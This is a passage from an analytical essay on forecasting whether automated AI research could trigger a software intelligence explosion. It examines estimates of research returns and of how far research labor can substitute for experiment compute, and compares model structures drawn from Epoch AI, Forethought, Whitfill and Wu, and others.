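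The estimate of r also depends on how the inputs are weighted. If staff doubles every year and deserves a weight of two thirds, r rises to about 1.3. Nobody outside the labs knows the correct weights. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems for research. If that share were 10 percent and this input grew a hundredfold in a year while the others tripled, total research input would grow about 4.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of threefold growth in efficiency by the logarithm of that figure gives 0.76 instead of 1. Even this could be misleading, since such a jump would interrupt steady progress, and the ratio understates r while progress speeds up.

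Newer figures suggest that compute is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spending also covers serving customers, so it can't simply replace experiment compute in the formula. And when chips get cheaper, compute grows faster than spending, so a forecaster who measures compute in dollars will underestimate research input and overestimate r.

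### Which way the errors push

Counting authors or employees can bias r in either direction. A new field starts with few specialists, so their number grows much faster than the wider pool of people whose work contributes to it. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which researchers developed for image recognition. Counting only language-model researchers therefore overestimates the growth of research input and makes the estimate of r too low. Bloom and colleagues ran into the same problem when they considered studying the falling price of light. The decline depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't construct a series that covered all of it.

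Changes in researcher quality would have a similar effect. If a lab grows by hiring people who are less productive than its early staff, its headcount grows faster than its research effort, and r comes out too low. The same happens if analysts count all employees when sales and support staff are growing faster than research staff. Leaving out experiment compute has the opposite effect when compute has grown faster than staff, because analysts then attribute to labor some of the progress that compute made possible. Correcting for this can lower r substantially when the stock of compute is fixed.

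The treatment of data probably matters most for the high estimates. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "algorithmic progress" for all gains in compute efficiency, including those from better data. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not radically different. Better data may explain much of that improvement. Developers have moved from barely filtered web text to carefully selected and often synthetic data. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

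Suppose that efficiency grows tenfold a year, but half of its doublings come from data the lab buys from outside. Algorithms alone then improve efficiency by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and r falls from 2.1 to 1.05. Whether a forecaster should make this correction depends on whether AI could take over the work on data. If it could, the gains should count toward r, but spending on data must also count as research input. If it couldn't, using the tenfold figure makes a software-only acceleration look much more likely than it is. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining data was probably a one-time gain, but that AI may be able to help produce the data used later in training. Existing measurements aren't good enough to show whether AI could take over this work.

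Training small models on the output of larger ones raises the same doubt. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. This saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but the larger model has to be trained first. Counting such gains as algorithmic progress without counting the larger model's compute makes the estimate of r too high.

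Correcting other omissions raises the estimate of r. Estimates for pretraining leave out most of the gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers improve a model's reasoning and usefulness. Forethought cites evidence that a single post-training innovation often improves performance in particular domains as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. It thinks that including improvements that multiply the gains from pretraining could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that including capabilities that efficiency figures miss could raise it by a similar amount. These adjustments bring its best guess to between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for fixed hardware. Both factors are guesses, however, so the higher range depends as much on judgment as on data. Progress may also look faster than it is if developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

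These statistical estimates could be too high or too low. Ho and colleagues assume in their model that every lab has equally good software at any given time. A critic has argued that dropping this assumption could change the results considerably, and Epoch AI acknowledges that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the estimate. In chess, too, people may put more effort into research when it looks promising. Promising conditions would then cause both the effort and the progress, so the estimated effect of effort on progress could be too large or too small.

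Having few observations makes the estimates more uncertain but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. The intervals in the table of software fields already reflect the small samples, but they assume that the equation is right and that the number of authors is a fair measure of research. Erdil and colleagues warn that such intervals understate the uncertainty a forecaster should have.

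Finally, all these estimates are based on research done by people, whose numbers grew by between a few percent a year and threefold. Automation could quickly multiply the research workforce by thousands. If work on that scale is hard to divide up and put back together, λ will be lower than the historical data suggest, and so will r. Better AI researchers could have the opposite effect if they find ideas that any number of ordinary researchers would have missed. Past data can't show which effect would be larger. They can only provide an estimate of r for the years just before automation. Forethought expects r to fall eventually as software approaches its physical limits, so the sooner AI takes over the research, the less r will have fallen by then.

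### How to measure r better

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, because efficiency estimates depend on these figures and outsiders' versions are uncertain. They would also like staff numbers broken down by seniority and by whether staff are researchers or engineers, and research spending broken down into people, experiments and AI labor. Total research spending would help too, but only with a suitable price index, since compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

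A regular series of measurements would be more useful than a single annual growth rate. Jones's equation has three unknowns (λ, β and the constant that sets the units), so even without noise, estimating them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, along with the research input between them. A lab that published both every quarter would reach that minimum within a year, though it would need many more measurements to deal with noise. Uneven growth in research input would also help, because when input and efficiency both grow smoothly, as in the American productivity data, researchers can't estimate λ and β separately. The recent surge in AI labor might provide that uneven growth, as long as labs record what else changed at the same time.

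Experiments could address some problems that more data would not, and Epoch AI argued in November 2025 that they were the best way to improve the evidence. A team could isolate the role of data by training an old algorithm and a new one on both old and new data, which makes four combinations. If the old algorithm does almost as well as the new one when both are trained on the new data, most of the supposed algorithmic progress was progress in data. The team should repeat the comparison with different amounts of compute, because an improvement that hardly matters in a small run may matter a great deal in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used small training runs to compare old and new algorithms. Epoch AI would like to see similar work at larger scales that also measures the gains from data and post-training, but few organizations outside the leading labs could afford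 it.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare the teams' progress. Random assignment would remove the bias that arises because promising projects attract more resources. The experiment would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones, although AI teams might not respond to extra resources in the same way as human teams.

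The cheapest option on their list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. Their answers for doubling both would give an estimate of λ for research effort as a whole, but not of β. Managers may also misjudge the effect of resources they have never had.

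## Estimating how far research labor can replace compute

Ten thousand times as much research labor would make research a hundred times as fast only if the elasticity of research speed with respect to labor stayed at one half, which is unlikely when labor grows far faster than the stock of chips. How quickly extra labor loses its value depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Published estimates of σ for AI research run from about zero to 2.6. A software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, is possible at the high end of that range and nearly ruled out at the low end.

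### A ceiling on what labor can do

Most of the debate uses a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

research effort = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labor and E is experiment compute, both measured as multiples of today's amounts, so research effort today is 1. For small changes from today, the weight α (alpha) is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labor. The exponent ρ (rho) determines σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ).

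If ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^α × E^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. The elasticity of one half in the opening example is a case of this.

When labor and compute are complements (ρ < 0), adding labor while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. If E is held at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero (at ρ = −1 it is 1/L), so the labor term disappears and research effort approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ). The table shows how much research effort grows when α is 0.5 and compute stays fixed.

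| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

σ makes little difference when labor increases tenfold, but it matters more than almost anything else in the model when labor increases ten-thousandfold. At that scale, a σ of 0.83 leads to a very different forecast from a σ of 1.

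The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on labor. If α is one third instead of one half, unlimited labor multiplies research effort by only 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. The ceiling applies to research effort, and the pace of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

In this formula the ceiling rises in proportion to E, so a lab could raise it by using more compute for research. But it can't find much more without buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers and moved that compute to research and training, it could have gotten a one-time increase of about two thirds.

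Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function into Jones's equation and work out when algorithms improve explosively on fixed compute. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- if σ is above 1, r must be above 1;
- if σ is exactly 1, α × r must be above 1;
- if σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve.

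Whitfill and Wu consider the third condition fairly implausible, because an explosion would then be possible even with a constant staff of human researchers.

A fast takeoff is still possible if σ is below 1. At ρ = −0.2, a lab whose labor force suddenly grew ten-thousandfold would do 15 times as much research. It might make several ordinary years of progress in the first year, then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

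### What four labs' spending reveals

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu look at how labs respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the most research for its money uses more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on σ. Suppose the relative price of compute halves. If σ is 1, the lab doubles its compute per researcher and divides its budget as before. If σ is 2.6, it uses about six times as much compute per researcher. If σ is zero, it doesn't change the mix at all. In symbols:

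ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

So σ is the slope of a line through the data. There are 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023. The method allows for lasting differences in productivity between labs. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where they existed and filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the cloud rental rates of the chips each lab probably used. The estimate relies mainly on compute becoming far cheaper relative to wages over the decade.

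The result is a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that experiments have to keep up with the size of the leading models. A test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to a model a million times larger, so the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. They define this as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well small tests predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a lab can run a thousand times as many, but the constant doesn't affect the estimate of σ. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

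Both results come from labs spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute itself is the input, labs were shifting toward something that had become cheaper, as firms do when inputs are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If experiments are the input, labs were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive, as firms do when they can't easily replace it.

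The table shows the estimates of σ from the main analysis and from five checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Input is total research compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
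| Compute priced differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last check tests whether something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, pushed up both wages and the use of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column but not quite of the left, where a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers σ to 0.89. A value below 1 means that labor and compute are complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell the difference. If α is 0.5, a σ of 0.89 would limit research effort to roughly 300 times today's level.

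Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Labs don't publish it year by year, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. In the second version, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the estimate needs that number to vary. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The close fit of the second version isn't reassuring either, because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

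The ratio itself now looks doubtful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that labs also spend compute on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models before the final run. The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024 implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, whereas the ratio assumes they used a third as much. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, both estimates of σ would stay the same, but if the size of the error changed over the decade, it would distort them.

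Whitfill and Wu offer an argument for each version. The first has better data. But adding training compute to the equation reverses the answer, which shouldn't happen if the first version were correct. That favors the second version, though not decisively, because adding a variable can also make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong. Training compute rose over the same years that chips became cheaper, and 27 observations are too few to separate the two trends reliably. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do.

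### The argument from manufacturing

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI labs, skeptics used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate that σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. It argues that this value would be enough to make a software-only explosion fizzle out "after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

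A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Tom Davidson answers the skeptics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. He can't say where the "order of magnitude" came from and reconstructs the argument as a sixfold ceiling on the speed of progress. The claim also follows from the feedback loop for moderate values of r. With equal weights on labor and compute, each extra percent of labor at first adds half a percent to research effort, and less as labor grows. Progress keeps accelerating only while r times that contribution is above 1. At ρ = −0.4 and an r of 3, the acceleration stops once efficiency, and with it AI labor, has grown 5.7-fold. For any r below about 3.5, it stops before efficiency has grown tenfold.

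Epoch AI adds two pieces of evidence from research itself. Among the fields of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, which suggests that experiments matter. Researchers have also been automating parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and recently AI coding tools, without any explosion of discoveries. Epoch AI admits the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception with a σ of 1 or more, but considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default.

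Forethought has good reasons to distrust the factory figure. In studies of this kind, the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold, while a takeoff forecast depends on what happens when labor grows a thousandfold or more. No one has tested the CES formula over such a range. This objection makes the estimate less informative, but it doesn't favor a higher σ over a lower one.

Other replies do support a higher estimate. Factory studies count workers but don't measure what happens when workers become smarter or think faster, and intelligence matters more in research than on an assembly line. Forethought cites a survey that asked only eight AI researchers how much faster a company's research would go if all its researchers were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, better staff alone would speed up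 research about as much as an unlimited number of staff could if σ were 0.7.

Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to give values of σ closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first but later invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. This adjustment takes years or decades in an economy. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work within days or weeks. That estimate may be too short, since a new way of doing research also needs testing, which uses compute.

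Some ways of improving AI may also need few large experiments. AI researchers might learn more from small tests, design better experiments, build better tools around existing models or have models produce their own training data. In the CES formula the scarcest input sets the limit, but a lab can concentrate on any one of these methods that compute doesn't limit. That method would have to keep working for many doublings, though, and some of these gains could run out quickly.

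Forethought relies most on judging how high the ceiling is, meaning the most that extra research labor could speed up AI software progress with compute fixed. It has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. It then considers how much faster AI software would improve if a lab suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. Ceilings below 10 seem implausible to Forethought, and ceilings below 30 seem somewhat implausible, so it expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0.

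This range comes from an intuition about maximum speed, and the values of ρ that match the intuition depend on α. Forethought gives labor and compute equal weights. If labor has a weight of one third, a maximum of 30 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, so anyone who shares the intuition should rule out more of the range. A skeptic can also accept a low maximum, which Forethought grants is worth exploring.

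It also argues that compute limits would matter little early on if ρ is in its preferred range, because the forecasts for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 stay close until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But the forecasts separate sooner than that. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by 6 if ρ is −0.2 and by 10 if ρ is 0, and a ten-thousandfold increase multiplies it by 15 and 100. Overall, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

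### Testing the formula on the past

Critics of a low σ also apply the formula to earlier years. In 2012, AlexNet, an image-recognition model, set off the boom in deep learning. Suppose that experiment compute has since grown 100-million-fold and the research workforce 3,000-fold, and that labor and compute matter equally today. The formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by about 1 percent if ρ = −0.4, or about 7 percent if ρ = −0.2. It is hard to believe that researchers contributed so little when a few of them were changing the field.

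The formula can avoid this result only if compute was almost the sole bottleneck then and has come into balance with labor now, which would be a convenient coincidence. It also treats compute and labor alike, so a low σ limits what extra compute can achieve with a fixed staff. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, today's researchers could never do more than 5.7 times as much research, however many chips they had. If σ were low, the share of labs' budgets spent on compute should also have fallen as chips got cheaper, but it rose.

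These objections are strong when E stands for raw compute but much weaker when it stands for near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown 100-million-fold and their price has risen. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, an individual lab may have kept its number of experiments steady by raising its research budget along with the size of its models.

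### When algorithms make experiments cheaper

The CES function describes how labor and compute combine at one moment, but not how accumulated ideas change both inputs over time. In the feedback loop, better algorithms may let a lab run both more AI researchers and more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a lab that tests ideas on models of that quality can run twice as many tests.

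Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency A lets a lab run 2^δ times as many useful experiments. AI labor grows in proportion to A, and experiments in proportion to A^δ. If σ is below 1 and δ (delta) is below 1, experiments eventually become the limit, so research effort grows only as fast as A^δ. Putting this into the equation for progress gives:

growth rate of A = A^(δλ−β), apart from a constant

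Progress then accelerates if δ × r is above 1. When δ is 1, labor and experiments grow together, so neither holds the other back and r only has to be above 1, whatever the value of σ. When δ is 0.5, r has to be above 2. When δ is zero, the condition can't hold unless ideas get easier to find, which is the result Whitfill and Wu derived for complements.

Their near-frontier version amounts to a δ of zero. Better algorithms make the final training run and the experiments more effective in the same proportion, so the number of experiments per frontier model doesn't change. A lab could get around this by not building smarter models for a while. It would train models of the same ability with less and less compute, run more and more of them as researchers, and later use that workforce to build something smarter.

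There is no good estimate of δ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds larger gains at large scales, which suggests that small experiments miss a lot. But Cunningham and colleagues note that labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up their training. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms. In that case, past experience would make δ look lower than it would be in a takeoff.

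### Correcting r for fixed compute

Even without a ceiling, fixed compute weakens the feedback loop. Many estimates of r apply when total research effort grows, but in a software-only takeoff only labor grows. With σ at 1, doubling labor multiplies research effort by 2^α, so r must be replaced with α × r. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, α is one third, and the correction divides r by three.

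This correction is large enough to change what most of the published estimates imply. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.63, well below the threshold. Forethought made a smaller allowance for fixed hardware, halving its best guess. Dividing its original range of 1 to 4 by three would give 0.33 to 1.33.

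Rough evidence suggests a compute share somewhat above one half. Researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion after subtracting all compute. Even if all of that paid for research labor, compute would still be 59 percent of research spending. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought the program would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.7. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a lower figure of one half.

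Spending shares equal elasticities only if labs choose their inputs well. If a lab hires too slowly or buys too many chips, its spending reflects what it believes each input is worth, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and that belief may be wrong. The shares also describe today's mix of inputs, and if σ differs from 1, the elasticity of research effort with respect to labor changes as labor grows, and so does the correction. The table gives the uncorrected r that a lab needs for progress to accelerate, assuming that compute makes up two thirds of spending today, that compute doesn't grow, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need.

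| σ | r needed at today's labor | at 100 times the labor | at 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 3 | 14 | 81 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 6.0 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Once research labor has grown a hundredfold, several published estimates of r for AI are high enough if labor and compute are moderate substitutes, but none is if they are even moderate complements. A forecaster who only divides r by three is assuming that σ is exactly 1, which is convenient but has little evidence behind it.

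### Experiments that could measure σ

The proposals of Cunningham and colleagues for measuring the returns to research would also provide evidence on σ, though some would do so better than others. The cheapest, a survey of research managers, would reveal little about σ. With equal weights and a λ of 1, doubling the number of researchers would bring 38 percent more progress if σ is 0.71, 41 percent if it is 1, and 46 percent if it is 2. Managers cannot judge the effect of doubling a team to within three percentage points. The survey could still show whether labor or compute matters more at present, which we need to know to correct r.

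A randomized experiment with larger differences in compute would be more informative. A lab could give some teams a tenth of the usual compute, which costs less than giving other teams ten times as much. If labor and compute have equal weights, the teams with less compute would progress at 24 percent of the normal pace if σ is 0.71, 32 percent if it is 1 and 43 percent if it is 2. Luck plays a large part in research, so the lab would need many teams to detect such gaps. The teams would also need enough time to change how they work, since a sudden cut shows only how well people cope with a shortage.

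AI labor makes it practical to test much larger differences in labor. A lab could give AI agents the same research problem many times, varying the number of agents and their compute budget separately. With a hundred times the labor and the same compute, progress would rise 3.9-fold if σ is 0.71, tenfold if it is 1 and thirtyfold if it is 2. Even a noisy experiment could detect differences that large. The result would apply to the AI systems tested, which may choose experiments less well than the systems that eventually take over the research.

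To keep costs down, such trials would probably use small models, so they couldn't show whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. To find out, a lab would have to take improvements that agents or people found in small runs and test them at successively larger scales. If most still worked, total research compute would be the better measure of the input, and the higher estimates of σ would deserve more weight. If most failed, the estimates near zero would deserve more weight. Cunningham and colleagues also ask labs to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of research over time. If those records included the size of each experiment, they would show whether the tests behind past improvements grew as fast as the models.

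## Model structures that change the answer

Forecasters who agree on r and σ can still reach opposite conclusions if they use different equations. The basic feedback loop treats AI research as one activity and algorithms as one quantity, measures AI ability on one scale, and leaves out money. Changing any of these assumptions can turn a forecast of acceleration into one of slowdown, or the reverse.

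### Research as many tasks

In the basic model, AI can do anything a researcher does, and a more efficient AI supplies more research labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. It defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An AI becomes more efficient when it writes better code with the same compute, and more capable when it takes on a new kind of task.

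To keep speeding up research, AI has to both become more efficient and take on new tasks. If it becomes more efficient but takes on no new tasks, the work people still do limits progress. If that is a tenth of the work, even unlimited AI labor could raise research output only tenfold if no task can replace another (σ = 0), or about 370-fold at the paper's central value for σ, 0.61. If AI takes on new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the lab has to spread the same compute over more work, and its automated workforce doesn't grow.

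Acceleration therefore requires two returns to be above 1:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1−σ) × growth rate of research input]

In the long run, the smaller return determines the outcome. In this model, the human-only share never reaches zero, but progress can keep accelerating if that share shrinks fast enough.

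Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the paper estimates capability from time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The paper attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to extra compute, and it leaves out the part due to compute.

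The resulting capability return is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency return is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of random draws of the inputs from plausible ranges. Only the efficiency return was below 1 in 37 percent of draws, only the capability return in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. The paper warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion.

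The efficiency return is too close to 1 to support a conclusion. The paper measures research input by staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Using the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for all inputs together lowers the efficiency return to 0.84. The high capability return is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that the time a task takes a person measures how hard it is for AI. Choosing the right experiment may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of coding. If each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30 percent of the remaining work and σ is zero, both within the paper's ranges, the capability return is 0.54. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

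### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Most takeoff models multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute, so doubling either has the same effect on capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* casts doubt on this. Cunningham and colleagues report that it estimates algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research input triples every year, r is 0.37 for small runs and 0.83 at the frontier, so there may be no single r to estimate.

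Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula for capability (C), where T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A is 50 and T is 100, capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises it to 10,000, but further improvements in algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more training compute. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency then drops from 1 to zero. Since the general condition for acceleration multiplies this response by the other two, acceleration on fixed compute becomes impossible, however high the returns to research are.

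Automating research would still make some difference under this formula. Once a lab has more good algorithms than it can use, each doubling of training compute quadruples capability. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, C would grow 16-fold a year, compared with 12-fold when efficiency triples each year and is still the limit. C would jump at first, then grow only slightly faster than before, at a rate that depends on the supply of chips.

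The formula is deliberately extreme. A lab with a fixed number of chips might look for algorithms that suit smaller runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

### When AI improves only part of the process

Another possibility is that AI is good at improving some parts of model training and not others. Suppose that training has two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. With AI labor proportional to overall efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration becomes:

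s × (1+λ) > 1+β

Here s is the share of total cost that comes from the process AI can improve. As AI makes that process cheaper, s falls, which weakens the acceleration.

With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2, and progress in the basic model speeds up indefinitely. In the two-process model, progress speeds up only while s is above 0.75. If s starts at 0.9, progress speeds up until AI has made its process three times as efficient. By then overall efficiency has risen 2.5-fold, and the pace of progress is about 20 percent higher than at the start. The pace then falls, and overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the other process does not become more efficient. If s starts at 0.5, progress slows from the beginning.

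Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with the largest gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

A METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, provides some evidence of this pattern. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but spending beyond the first few thousand dollars achieved little. This result comes from a single run, and a better model might get further before it stalls. If each new model brought another round of cheap improvements, the resulting spurts could look much like steady acceleration.

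More efficient ways of running models give a lab more AI researchers, who can improve training, and better training produces models that find still more efficient ways of running. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop and the training loop can together sustain an acceleration even if the training loop alone is too weak. However, they take the NanoGPT result as a sign that the additional loop is currently weak.

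### Fast progress in AI and slow progress elsewhere

A narrow acceleration in AI research spreads to other work only to the extent that better algorithms improve AI's broader abilities, a link that Cunningham and colleagues model separately. Suppose every 10 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 3 percent faster. If the same gain weakens the link by 3 percent, broader abilities keep improving at a constant pace. If it weakens the link by 5 percent, their improvement slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

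Mathematics shows how quickly AI can improve where computers can check the answers. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to follow the same path because its results are also easy to verify. That is a good argument for acceleration in fields like these, but it doesn't show that sales, management or nursing would improve at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

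A shortage of data could keep the two kinds of ability apart for a long time if AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job, because collecting them would take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way the gap could close, in which an AI that is only trying to score well on benchmarks discovers how to learn from far fewer examples. Nobody has measured how likely this is, so a forecaster should give separate dates for an acceleration in AI research and one in the economy.

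### Revenue, chips and data

All these models hold compute fixed, but better AI earns money that can buy more compute. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. If such a chip earned $20 or even $200 an hour, companies would invest trillions of dollars in making more.

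Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a general method for combining such loops. They list everything that builds up over time, such as algorithms, chips and data, and record how strongly each one speeds up the growth of every other in a table of numbers, or matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of all the loops together, is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a sum of three terms. Provided that neither better algorithms nor extra training compute and data would sustain an acceleration alone, AI progress accelerates if:

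research loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

The first term is the product of three responses from the model with fixed compute. The second term doesn't require AI to do any research, because a company that sells better models can afford larger training runs, which produce still better models.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so this loop already exists. Its strength is hard to judge because the labs get most of their money from investors, who are paying for expected rather than current revenue. Data center construction also meets resistance, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

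### A threshold and a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is:

gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system ÷ rise in difficulty

The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. The share matters because a lab may lose many of its AI's good ideas to slow reviews, failed tests or a shortage of experiments. A lab with human reviewers can still have a high share if it handles these ideas well.

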